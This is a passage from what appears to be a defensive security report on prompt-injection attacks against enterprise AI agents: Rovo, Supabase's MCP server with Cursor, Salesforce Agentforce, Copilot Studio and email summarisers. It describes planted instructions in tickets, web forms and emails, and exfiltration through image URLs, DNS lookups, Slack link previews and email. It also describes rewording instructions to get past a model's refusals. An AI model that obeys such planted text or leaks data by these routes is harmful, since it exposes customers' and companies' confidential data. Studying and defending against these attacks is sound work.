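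Atlassian's chief information security officer, David Cross, also stresses permissions, writing in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'* that Rovo is "always respecting the user's permissions". But the wider an employee's permissions, the more data an attacker can take this way. Cross adds that the white paper explains how Atlassian detects prompt injection. When PromptArmor tested Rovo, any detection it had at the time did not stop the attack.

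### Varonis's separate finding

Two days after PromptArmor's article, Varonis published *RovoBlast* (2026), which describes an attack on Rovo that needed neither a file nor a ticket. A link to Rovo's chat could include a ready-made prompt, and if a signed-in employee clicked the link, Rovo ran the prompt as though the employee had typed it.

| | PromptArmor | Varonis |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker put the instruction | In a file | In a link |
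| What the employee did | Uploaded the file and asked for help with tickets | Clicked the link |
| How the data left | Rovo opened a web address containing it | Rovo requested an image from a web address containing it |
| Reported to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Published | 5 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Fixed | Not at publication, and no confirmed fix since | 8 July 2026 |

The link flaw is documented on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker describes taking a private access key from a Confluence page. The same method worked on Jira and on connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. The prompt presented the theft as a request for help with a picture. To fetch the picture, Rovo first had to complete its address with the confidential data.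 This indirect wording got past the model's safeguards. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward.

Varonis also points to ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that browses websites in several steps, as a built-in way to send data out. Varonis learned what ResearchAgent could do partly by asking Rovo, and models sometimes describe their own tools wrongly. The stolen key is stronger evidence that data can leak, because it reached the researcher's server.

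Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers, so such links no longer run a prompt automatically. Four weeks later, on 5 August, PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable to instructions in a file, which suggests that the fix had not changed Rovo's ability to send data out in a web address.

PromptArmor received a case number from Atlassian on 25 May and wrote again on 4 June and 29 July. It says it published because it heard nothing more. Atlassian may not have rejected the report, since the link flaw took eight months from report to fix and PromptArmor waited about ten weeks.

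### Switching off a feature and removing a capability

The companies most worried about leaks may have thought they were safe from PromptArmor's attack, because Rovo had a setting that turned off web search for the whole organisation. In a forum post about Rovo's agents, Atlassian told customers that with this setting off, agents "will stay strictly internal". PromptArmor turned it off, and the attack still worked. (As The Hacker News points out, nobody else has reported reproducing that result.)

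Searching the web takes two tools, one that returns a list of pages for a query and one that opens a page from the list. According to PromptArmor, the setting removed the search tool but left Rovo with the tool for opening pages. An employee would have found that web search no longer worked. The attacker did not need search, because the planted instruction already contained the address of the attacker's site.

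The administrator had switched off a feature, which is something users see and ask for, but the capability behind it remained. A capability is something the software can do when the model calls a tool, and one capability may serve several features. To remove this one, Atlassian would have to remove Rovo's page-opening tool or block its requests to outside sites at the network level. Either change would stop data from leaving that way, whatever the planted instruction said.

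As of December 2026, Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes a "Web access" switch, which controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and a separate "Web search" switch. Turning off web access should block the route that PromptArmor used if the switch works as described, but nobody seems to have published a test. The page does not mention PromptArmor, and it is unclear when Atlassian added the "Web access" switch or whether it did so in response. Atlassian does not appear to have announced a fix.

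Administrators can still make the old mistake of turning off only web search. Web search requires web access, but web access works without web search, so Rovo can still open pages. Both settings are on by default. Atlassian also warns that a connected tool may keep working when web access is off, and such a tool might send data out by another route. PromptArmor also noticed that Rovo displays images from web addresses in its answers. The employee's browser may load these images itself, in which case restricting Rovo would not necessarily stop them from loading.

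The controls for turning off Rovo altogether are similarly limited. If a company blocks Rovo only in Jira Service Management because it considers tickets from the public too risky, Rovo might still read them when an employee uses it from another product. The Hacker News reports that on a site with several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as one of those products still has Rovo on. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access* states that if AI is active for any app on a site, it "can access and use data from any apps on the site".

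Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services from Rovo and keeping legal, personnel and financial records out of it. Atlassian has announced paid controls that are meant to block confidential data from entering Rovo through prompts or connected sources. These measures would reduce what an attacker could steal by any route. They do less to protect the tickets themselves, because a support assistant has to read them.

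A company can test the web setting itself. An administrator turns web access off, asks Rovo to open an address on a server the company controls, and checks the server's log for the request. The log is more reliable than Rovo's reply, because Rovo may say it cannot open web pages when the tool still works. A planted instruction might then get Rovo to open a page even though the administrator's request did not.

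## Supabase, 2025: a support message read by an assistant with full database access

In July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis described a case where a request just to read support tickets was enough to leak data, whereas the engineer in Cato's demonstration had asked for help resolving a ticket. A developer asked an AI assistant to list the latest tickets. The assistant read a customer's message containing a planted instruction, fetched secret tokens from another table in the same database, and wrote them into the customer's ticket.

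This was a demonstration on a database set up for the purpose and hosted by Supabase, a company that hosts databases for software developers. In September 2025, Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is only mildly reassuring, because the assistant's queries would look much like the developer's own in a log.

### Three roles in one database

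The help desk in the demonstration kept its tickets and messages in ordinary database tables. Another table held integration tokens, the kind of key that a company's software uses to log in to other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three roles involved (Pomerium sells access controls for AI agents):

| Who | Database role | Tickets and messages | Secret tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
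| Customer | Public | Own ticket only | No access |
| Support worker | Support | Can read and reply | No access |
| Developer's assistant | Service account | Full access | Full access |

The developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and had connected the assistant to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The assistant looked up how the database was organised and fetched the newest ticket. It then ran two SQL commands that the developer had not asked for. One read every row of the token table, and the other added the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer could see by refreshing the page.

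The planted instruction included the token table's name, which an outsider would not normally know. But Supabase gives the assistant a tool that lists all the tables, so an attacker could probably describe the kind of table they wanted and let the model find it.

The company had denied both roles that handle customers' messages access to the tokens. If the support worker had opened the same ticket with an assistant limited to the support role, the database would not have returned the tokens. They leaked because a developer looked at the tickets with a tool meant for building software.

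### Row-level security and the account that skips it

Postgres, the database program Supabase uses, has two layers of access rules. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) explains that grants determine whether a role can use a table at all, and row-level security determines which of its rows the role can see. A row-level rule for a table of messages might require the customer number on the ticket to match the logged-in customer's. If a faulty web page then requests everyone's messages, the database still returns only that customer's.

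Some programs need access to all the data, such as one that sends the monthly invoices. Supabase provides a service account for these programs called `service_role`, which row-level rules do not restrict. The account is reasonably safe when a company's own code uses it, because programmers have decided in advance which queries the code can send. When a language model uses it, the queries depend on the text the model has just read, which may include a customer's message.

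Supabase objected that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which it said stays fully enforced, although the server may run with higher privileges. That is technically correct, since the database applied its rules to every role they covered. But here the server ran the query under a higher-privileged role that the rules did not cover, so even perfectly written rules on the token table would have made no difference.

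### Supabase's first measures and its complaint

A Supabase engineer replied publicly that the company had added three protections a few weeks earlier. Its setup instructions now recommended read-only mode, its server attached a warning to query results, and its automated tests checked that even weaker models resisted the attack. The engineer said the published attacks had stopped working, but acknowledged that these protections did not solve prompt injection.

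The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting security flaws or answered the company's messages. This is only Supabase's account. Researchers usually report a flaw privately first, so that the vendor can fix it before attackers hear about it. Advance notice would have given Supabase time to warn its users, but probably not to fix the flaw completely, since the company attributes the problem to how language models use tools, not to a fault in its server.

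### Read-only access

In read-only mode, Supabase's server runs every query as a database user that cannot change anything. The database therefore rejects the attack's second command, even if the assistant follows the planted instruction. According to Supabase, the mode also disables the server's other tools for making changes, including one that installs small programs on Supabase's servers. An attacker might otherwise have used such a program to send data out.

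The first command still works in read-only mode, so the assistant can read the tokens into its context. It cannot write them back to the database, but it may have other ways to send them out. Cursor can make web requests, for example, and the developer may have connected it to a help desk or mailbox. Pomerium argues that read-only mode stops the data from getting out, but this is true only if the assistant has no other way to send it.

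Supabase recommends two further limits, neither of which would have prevented this leak. Developers can restrict the server to one project, but the tickets and tokens were in the same project. They can also switch off groups of tools, but the attack needed only the tool that runs SQL, which the developer was using to list the tickets.

A safer setup would give the assistant its own database role that can read only the ticket tables. The planted instruction could still expose other customers' tickets, but not the tokens.

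### A support email that reached a developer's computer

Data can also leak when no database is involved. In August 2025 Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity published an attack on Cursor through Jira. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* notes that many companies automatically copy tickets from a help desk such as Zendesk into Jira. An outsider can therefore put text into a Jira ticket by emailing the support address, and a developer who sees it there may assume a colleague wrote it.

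Simakov tested this in Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the assistant uses its tools without asking for approval. Simakov first put a request for access keys in the ticket, and Cursor refused on security grounds. Simakov then rewrote the ticket to give the keys a harmless name and describe what they looked like. This time Cursor searched the company's code, found a login token and disclosed it.

Cursor could leak the token by posting it in a comment on the Jira ticket, because some companies automatically copy these comments to the customer's Zendesk ticket. It could also leak the token by requesting a web address that contains it.

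In another test, Simakov tried to extract dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, stored on the developer's computer outside the code folder. Cursor's setting for protecting such files was on but did not stop the assistant from reading them. Cursor refused several attempts, then followed an encoded instruction presented as troubleshooting information. It found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them, but did not send it because Simakov had switched auto-run off as a precaution.

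Both tests were demonstrations. They show that limiting a database connection is not enough, because these secrets were in files on the developer's computer. Read-only access to Jira would have blocked the comment but not the web request.

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) adds that the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. Snyk's security scanner would have missed it because it checked only the MCP servers users had added. Snyk then extended the scanner to cover Cursor's built-in tools. A company that reviews only its Supabase connection could make the same mistake. Even with that connection in read-only mode, a planted message could still contain instructions for Cursor to read the tokens and put them in a web address.

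Zenity reported the attack to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later that this was a known issue and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk, but it did not promise a fix. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also suggested listing sensitive files in the settings file `.cursorignore` so that the assistant does not process them.

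Taken literally, the advice about trusted content rules out connecting Cursor to any help desk. It is also hard to follow, because Jira looks like an internal tool and developers may not know that customers' emails end up in it. The settings file helps protect secrets stored with the code, but Zenity Labs warns that it is not a guaranteed safeguard, and the Amazon credentials were in a different folder.

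### Marking query results as untrusted

Supabase's server wraps each query result in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the result. This wrapping has the same weakness as the role labels around a ticket, and Supabase calls it "not foolproof". In its September post, Supabase also mentioned experiments with a second model that looked for dangerous content, and concluded that its guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

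The automated tests have a similar limit. They can show that a particular planted instruction fails on a particular model, but an attacker can keep changing the wording, as Simakov did after each refusal.

Supabase tested weaker models, assuming they are easier to fool. That is usually sensible, but a weak model might resist an encoded instruction like Simakov's only because it cannot decode it.

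Suppose the wrapping reduced an attack's chance of success to 1%. If an assistant read 200 of an attacker's messages and each attempt was independent, the attacker would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, the database rejects every write from a user without write access, no matter how many are attempted. Wrapping results is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops some attacks, but a company should not rely on it to keep secrets.

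### Approval by the developer

Supabase also advises developers to approve every tool call by hand. This is more likely to work here than in Costello's ServiceNow test, because the developer had asked for a list of tickets and would have seen a command that read a table of tokens. Most developers would recognise that as wrong.

Developers would have to read the command before approving it, though, and Supabase expects them to tire of this just as help desk staff do. It also warns that an attacker may hide part of a command off-screen. Simakov says auto-run mode, which skips approval, is common.

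Supabase is also redesigning its product for agents that work without supervision. Agents now create about 60% of the databases on its platform, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026). Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, said the company wants agents to do their job "without human intervention", and acknowledged that this raises the question of how to keep everything secure. Supabase can rely less on manual approval as more developers let agents work unsupervised.

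### Keeping the assistant away from production data

Supabase's main advice to developers in September 2025 was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data (the live data of real customers), and to use a separate development database or an anonymised copy instead. A planted instruction may still work in that setup, but the attacker gets nothing of value.

This is the most reliable of Supabase's remedies, because it doesn't depend on the model refusing, on someone finding every way data could leak, or on a developer paying attention. But a development database copied from the live one contains the same customer data unless someone removes it, and any working keys left in it are just as useful to a thief.

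Many of the people the advice is meant for will not follow it. Supabase itself notes that people who build software by describing it to an AI often work directly on the live database.

Supabase's advice also doesn't suit a help desk. A developer can test a ticket summariser on invented tickets, but the summariser has to read real ones once it is in use, so following the advice means choosing a different connection. The company does say that its MCP server is only for development and testing. For developers who run the whole system themselves, it suggests separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that controls the tools.

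Developers using Supabase can work on a branch, a separate copy of a project, and later merge their changes into the live version. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that until November 2026, an access token limited to development could perform that merge and so change the live project. Supabase now requires permission to write to production for a merge, but older tokens with full access are exempt.

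### Running queries as the signed-in user

In October 2026 Supabase published a design better suited to live data. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) explains how a company can let customers use its app through an AI assistant. The customer signs in, and every tool call runs with that customer's permissions, so row-level security applies. The tools need no service account, and developers can limit each one to a fixed query, such as listing up to 20 of the user's unfinished tasks.

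A company could build an assistant for its support staff in the same way. The planted message from General Analysis's demonstration would then fail, because the support role cannot read the token table and the assistant could not write its own SQL.

Other customers' tickets would be less safe, because support staff are allowed to read them. If the assistant could also post replies, a planted instruction might still get it to copy one customer's ticket into another's, as in Cato's demonstration.

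### Supabase's current defaults

When General Analysis published its demonstration, developers had to run Supabase's MCP server themselves or use another company's hosting. Supabase (2025) launched its own hosted version on 3 October, less than three weeks after advising developers to keep agents away from production data. At first, anyone who connected an AI program through a browser sign-in had to grant it all permissions or none.

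Read-only mode and the restriction to one project are still optional. Developers turn them on by adding settings to the server's web address. Without those settings, as of July 2026, the assistant can change data and reach every project in the account. Supabase says that addresses copied from its dashboard or documentation include the settings, but the sample configuration on the server's GitHub page does not. Seven of the eight groups of tools are on by default. The eighth, for file storage, is off to limit the number of tools, not for security.

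The main change came in August 2026, when Supabase introduced access tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions. Before then, a token for its management tools allowed anything its owner could do. The MCP server has accepted the limited tokens since 6 October. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that SQL queries made with such a token are read-only unless the developer has granted write access to the database. The token can therefore prevent the write-back in General Analysis's demonstration even if the developer forgets the read-only setting.

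New tokens from the dashboard are limited by default, according to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, but developers can still create ones with full access. Older full-access tokens remain valid until they expire or someone deletes them, and they cover projects created after they were issued. The limits apply to the database as a whole, not to individual tables, so a token that lets an assistant read support tickets does not by itself stop it from reading a table of secrets.

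In September 2025 Supabase also announced a "production mode" that would block riskier actions on databases with real customer data. The mode was not among the server's listed options in July 2026.

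## Salesforce, 2025 and 2026: three leaks through web forms and the fixes that followed

In the Supabase demonstration, the customer collected the stolen tokens by refreshing their own ticket. Someone who submits a sales-enquiry form on a company's website never sees the resulting record. Even so, between September 2025 and September 2026 three security companies showed that text typed into such a form could make Salesforce's AI agents send out customer data.

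Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of their customers, contacts and deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature turns each enquiry from a public web form into a lead, the record of a possible customer. Another feature, Web-to-Case, turns enquiries into support tickets. Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work on these records.

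A lead suits an attacker for the same reasons a ticket does. Anyone can create one without a login, the text stays in the company's records, and it enters a model's context when an employee asks about it. But the attacker can't read a reply on the lead, so the researchers had to find other ways to get the data out. Most of these would also work from a help desk, so the Salesforce cases show how data could still leak after a company has stopped its agent from replying to tickets.

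All three cases were demonstrations, and all three began with a planted instruction in a Web-to-Lead form.

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Noma Security, 25 September 2025 | Capsule Security, April 2026 | Zenity Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| Data reached | Email addresses of leads | Lead records in bulk | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses |
| Exit route | An image on a domain that Salesforce trusted | An email | Image addresses, domain lookups and link previews in Slack |
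| Salesforce's response | Enforced its list of trusted addresses on 8 September 2025 | Said it had fixed the scenario and made confirmation the default for email | Fixed the way around the list on 18 August 2026 and the Slack problems by 21 September |

### ForcedLeak: a picture from a trusted domain

Noma's researchers extracted the data through the web address of an image, as Varonis later did with Rovo. Agentforce's chat window displayed HTML, the language of web pages, so the model could write a tag that made the employee's browser automatically load an image from an address containing customers' details.

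The technique is well known. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of Microsoft's Bing chat.

A website's standard defence against unwanted images is a content security policy, a list sent with each page of the only domains from which the browser may load content. Salesforce had such a policy, but one of the listed domains had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5, according to the news report *Prompt injection – and a $5 domain* (2025). Browsers that followed Salesforce's policy would then load images from a server the researchers controlled.

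The researchers put a short list of requests in the lead form's description field. As Willison recounts in *ForcedLeak*, one was a question about mixing colours, another asked for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last asked for a preview image with those addresses in its URL. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, it worked through the list. The question about colours had nothing to do with sales, so the agent's answer suggests that nothing confined it to its job.

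Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma published a proof of concept, but some later accounts made it sound as if an attack was in progress. Varonis (2025), for example, called the flaw "not theoretical" and "actively exploitable" on 30 October, more than seven weeks after Salesforce had fixed it.

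Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing its Trusted URLs list for Agentforce and Einstein, its older family of AI features. BeyondMachines explains that the services behind Agentforce now check addresses against the list, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent produce or call a link to an unlisted site. This check runs on Salesforce's side, in addition to the one in the employee's browser.

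Salesforce told Hackread, for the article *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". The patches did not stop the injection itself, so an agent might still have answered Noma's planted questions, but the picture used to send out the answers would not have loaded.

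Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions. That was sensible because a planted instruction does nothing until somebody asks the AI about the record. An instruction submitted in July could have stayed inactive until a salesperson asked about that lead in October.

### PipeLeak: the agent's own email

Seven months after ForcedLeak, Capsule Security got an Agentforce agent to email out sales leads by planting an instruction in a lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review the submitted lead, it called the function GetLeadsInformation to collect other leads and sent them to an outside address. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent could send this way, so one form submission could have exposed a large part of a company's list of prospects.

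The list of trusted addresses did not prevent this, because it restricts only web addresses and an email can carry data without one. An agent working in sales also routinely emails strangers, so a mail server cannot easily distinguish a message full of stolen leads from a price quotation.

Email should have been an obvious route by then. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a Zenity Labs experiment published on 7 July 2025, three weeks before Noma reported ForcedLeak. Zenity copied the design of a showcase agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents. When Zenity emailed the copy a planted instruction, the copy emailed back customer data from Salesforce. The article's author generally distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but found this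 one sobering. The agent ran on Microsoft's software, so no change to Agentforce would have stopped the leak, but Salesforce could have learned that email needed its own check.

Salesforce's response to PipeLeak is harder to establish than its response to ForcedLeak. Capsule says that when it published, Salesforce had issued neither a public advisory nor a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a flaw. Claw Times, citing the technology site VentureBeat, reports that a Salesforce spokesperson then said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now need a person's confirmation by default before they send email.

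The evidence for the new default is therefore a spokesperson's statement reported in the press. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, also mentions patches from Salesforce, but an AI wrote that summary from news coverage, so it adds little. Its title also suggests that real data leaked, while the entry describes flaws that Capsule discovered. The spokesperson's statement is plausible, and a customer can check it in minutes by asking a test agent to send an email and seeing whether it asks before sending.

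Confirmation has the weaknesses described for ServiceNow's agents, but it should work fairly well against this attack if the employee sees the email itself. Someone who asked for a review of one enquiry should notice that the email contains fifty other people's details.

An automatic rule about recipients would be less tiring, but the obvious one, letting the agent write only to the email address on the lead it is working on, would fail because the attacker filled in that address. Limiting the content would work better, for example by stopping the agent from including anything from a second lead. Even a crude limit on the number of records per request would have turned Capsule's bulk copy into a small leak.

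### SalesBleed: past the list of trusted addresses

Zenity Labs found a way around the fix that Salesforce had made after ForcedLeak. It reported the flaws on 1 June 2026, nearly nine months after Salesforce began enforcing the list.

As before, the entry point was a lead form, and the attack began when an employee asked Agentforce to process a new lead. The test used a standard agent for general CRM work. Its Query Records tool could read the company's leads and its accounts (records of customer companies). Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's remark that the planted text asked for company names and deal sizes but "could have asked for anything" the tool could reach.

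By then, Agentforce searched each answer for web addresses before showing it and redacted any that were not on the trusted list. The filter and the browser use different code to recognise addresses, so the filter can pass something as ordinary text that the browser then treats as an address and contacts. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, explains that Salesforce's filter mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters. Zenity planted an instruction for the agent to write an image address that exploited these errors.

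Antipov says the data left in the request for the image, while Poireault calls the method DNS-based, referring to the domain name system, the internet's directory. The two descriptions are compatible, because a browser has to look up a domain name before it can request an image from it, and the lookup can also carry data.

Computers reach each other by numerical address, so a browser must first look up the address that belongs to a name. It sends a query to a directory server, usually run by the company or its internet provider. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner's server receives queries for any name ending in that domain, including newly invented ones. If an attacker owns the domain and the invented part contains a customer's name and the size of a deal, the attacker has the data as soon as the query arrives,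 even if no image loads and the reply is that the name doesn't exist.

A lookup carries much less data than an image address. A full domain name can have only about 250 characters, roughly a thirtieth of what many web servers accept in an address, and allows few kinds of punctuation. That is enough for a deal size or a password, but a long support ticket would take dozens of lookups. However, lookups can get through where web requests can't. Many companies block their computers from contacting unknown websites but still let them look up unknown names, so the lookup has already delivered the data by the time the firewall rejects the web request.

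### A warning that came too late

Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content after the request with the data had already gone out. An employee who reads such a notice will probably feel reassured and carry on. A security team that counts these notices to measure its protection would record a successful theft as a prevented one.

A filter therefore has to finish before any other program acts on the answer. Antipov compares the case with one in Kiro, an AI code editor, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it. In both products, the user saw a control that appeared to come before the action but actually came after it. Until a company tests the order of events, it should treat a "blocked" notice as a possible leak and check its network logs for the address concerned.

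### Previews and messages in Slack

Zenity found another way to leak data through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. If an agent posts a link to an attacker's server with customer data in the address, Slack sends the data to the attacker as soon as the message appears, without anyone clicking. The request comes from Slack's servers, so the affected company's firewall and employees' browsers cannot block it, and the company's network logs will not show it.

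The agent could also reply in Slack conversations without asking anyone to confirm, and its messages did not show clearly who had prompted them. An outsider could plant instructions in a sales form, and when an employee later asked about the lead, the agent would post a harmful link for colleagues to see under its own name. Cato had described a similar danger in Jira, where a model comments on tickets under a trusted name. Posting the link leaks no data, but an employee who follows it and enters a password on a fake page gives the attacker a login, which may be worth more than a list of deals.

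In April, Salesforce had reportedly begun requiring confirmation by default before an agent sends an email. Zenity's report of 1 June shows that this change did not cover Slack replies, although both actions let an agent send text under the company's name. If Salesforce had applied the new default to every action that sends something, an employee would have had to approve Zenity's phishing message.

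Salesforce repaired the link filter on 18 August 2026, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who was behind them, and on 21 September it confirmed that risky Slack actions required confirmation by default. This last fix came 16 weeks after the report, and Zenity published its findings three days later. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the flaws have no CVE number and that no public source reports anyone exploiting them.

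### ShareLeak: Microsoft's version of the flaw

Along with PipeLeak, Capsule disclosed a similar flaw in Copilot Studio and called it ShareLeak. The attacker typed into a public comment field on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and data inside a company. The comment imitated a system message, the part of the context that normally holds the operator's rules. The agent received the comment along with its real rules and followed the false ones. This fits the finding by Ye and his co-authors that models judge a text's role largely by how it sounds.

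Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers had nothing to install. A week later the flaw received a public entry as CVE-2026-21520. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and reports that an attacker could view sensitive information over the network without logging in.

Microsoft and Salesforce faced nearly the same problem, but Microsoft documented it better. A vendor can repair a flaw in a cloud service without the customer's help, so a CVE number is mainly useful as a record of past exposure. A company that reads the CVE lists learns that its Copilot Studio agents may have leaked data before 15 January and can search its logs for that period. Salesforce customers had to rely on the press for information about PipeLeak.

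The entry's classification is less helpful. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) classifies ShareLeak as command injection, the failure to neutralise special elements in a command. A planted instruction is made up of ordinary sentences and has no such elements, so the label encourages the same mistake as the comparison with SQL injection, even if Microsoft's patch is sound.

### What a list of trusted addresses achieves

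Like Supabase's read-only mode, a list of trusted addresses does not depend on the model's judgement. An attacker has to find a fault in the list to get past it, and once the vendor repairs that fault, it generally stays repaired. After September 2025 the simplest form of the image attack no longer worked against Agentforce, and it took specialists to find a way around the filter. That makes the setting well worth having for a company with many agents and few security staff.

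The disclosures show, however, that such a list can fail in several ways. A domain can change owners after it is listed, so somebody has to renew every domain on the list or take it off. ForcedLeak was possible because nobody had done so. This is easier with a short list, and an entry for one exact address is safer than an entry for a whole domain and everything under it. The software must also recognise every address that a browser or a chat service would recognise, which Salesforce's filter did not do until August 2026.

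A correct list of allowed sites can also fail if one of those sites passes data along. In June 2026 Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that began when an employee clicked a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious links were unlikely to block it. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the attacker got Bing to fetch an outside address that contained the stolen data. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* calls Bing an "unwitting relay". According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack also depended on a race condition in how Copilot displayed HTML, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. This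 timing problem resembles Agentforce's late warning. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Large sites offer many such relays because they fetch pages for previews, translate them, shorten links and store user uploads. Before adding a domain to the list, an administrator would have to consider whether its owner is honest and also what an attacker could make the site do with a URL, which few administrators could determine for a search engine.

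Microsoft 365 Copilot has had other leaks of this kind. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to get data out of it, a year after a similar attack called EchoLeak. All three start from an email and require no click. ReLeak is the work of researchers at Cato Networks, the company behind the Jira demonstration, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents it as a campaign by hackers to steal data from victims.

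Each time, Salesforce blocked only the route that researchers had reported, as happened with most of the leaks that Willison lists. The list of web addresses did not stop leaks by email, and requiring confirmation for email did not stop leaks through Slack.

Salesforce could instead have listed every action by which an agent's output can cause one computer to contact another, including actions by the browser that displays the answer and the services that preview it. One rule could then cover them all, such as banning addresses that the agent composed itself and requiring confirmation for every message that leaves the company. The chat window could go further and show no images from the web, since a salesperson reading about a lead seldom needs them. Salesforce would then have no image list to maintain.

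None of the reported fixes reduced what the agent could read. Of the three conditions in Willison's "lethal trifecta", Salesforce addressed only the agent's ability to send data out. In each demonstration, the employee had asked about a single lead. An agent with access to that lead alone could have sent the attacker little beyond what the attacker had typed into the form. Sales staff would lose some convenience, because the agent could not check whether the enquiry came from an existing customer, but ordinary software could do this by comparing the email address with the company's accounts and giving the model a yes or a no.

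## Summarisers without tools: altered summaries and exposed staff notes

A summariser that can read only one ticket and has no tools cannot look up other customers, send email or open web addresses. But staff and other programs still rely on its summary, which a planted instruction can change. Researchers have demonstrated false summaries and misleading links, though with emails and web pages instead of tickets. The argument that staff notes can leak, or that a summary can mislead a second model, is based mainly on how help desks store and display text.

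### False and incomplete summaries

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a brief request to summarise it. The recipient of the test email saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009. Most of the extra text was an instruction planted in white, zero-size letters. It gave a false invoice amount and date and told the model not to mention the change.

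| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount (€46,200) | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No summary hinted that the email contained two versions of the facts. The "10 of 10" result is narrower than it looks, because Gibney set the model's randomness to zero, which makes ten runs on one email almost the same as one run repeated. Gibney also deliberately left out every recommended protection, though that may still be realistic. ReversingLabs quotes Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at Secure.com, who calls this "a known design flaw that teams keep shipping anyway".

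In September Gibney found that the planted text did not need to be hidden. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) explains that Gibney put a forged second message, with its own sender, date and subject lines, inside the body of the email. The forgery was either in plain view, below 30 blank lines or invisible, and each version was tested with and without an instruction to the model. All 60 summaries included the false amount of €46,200, with or without the instruction, when the real invoice was for €8,650. The summaries of versions with the instruction also left out all four true facts that Gibney checked for.

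The same trick should work on tickets that reach the summariser as one joined transcript. A customer could type a fake staff reply in the middle of a message, with an employee's name, a date and a claim that a supervisor has approved the refund. The model may have no way to tell that the customer wrote it, and a filter that looks for commands would find none.

Gibney recommends checking a summary against its source. That would have caught the August attack if the software compared the summary with the visible text, where €46,200 did not appear. A visible forged reply would pass this check because the false claim is in the ticket, so the software would also have to check who made the claim.

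An attacker would gain most from lies that change what staff do next:

- **Urgency.** A summary that calls a report of stolen data a routine question could leave it in the queue for days.
- **Identity.** If the summary says the customer has already passed an identity check, an employee may reset a password for an impostor, who can then log in and read the account's data.
- **Prior approval.** An employee may send out a copy of a contract because the summary says a manager agreed to it.

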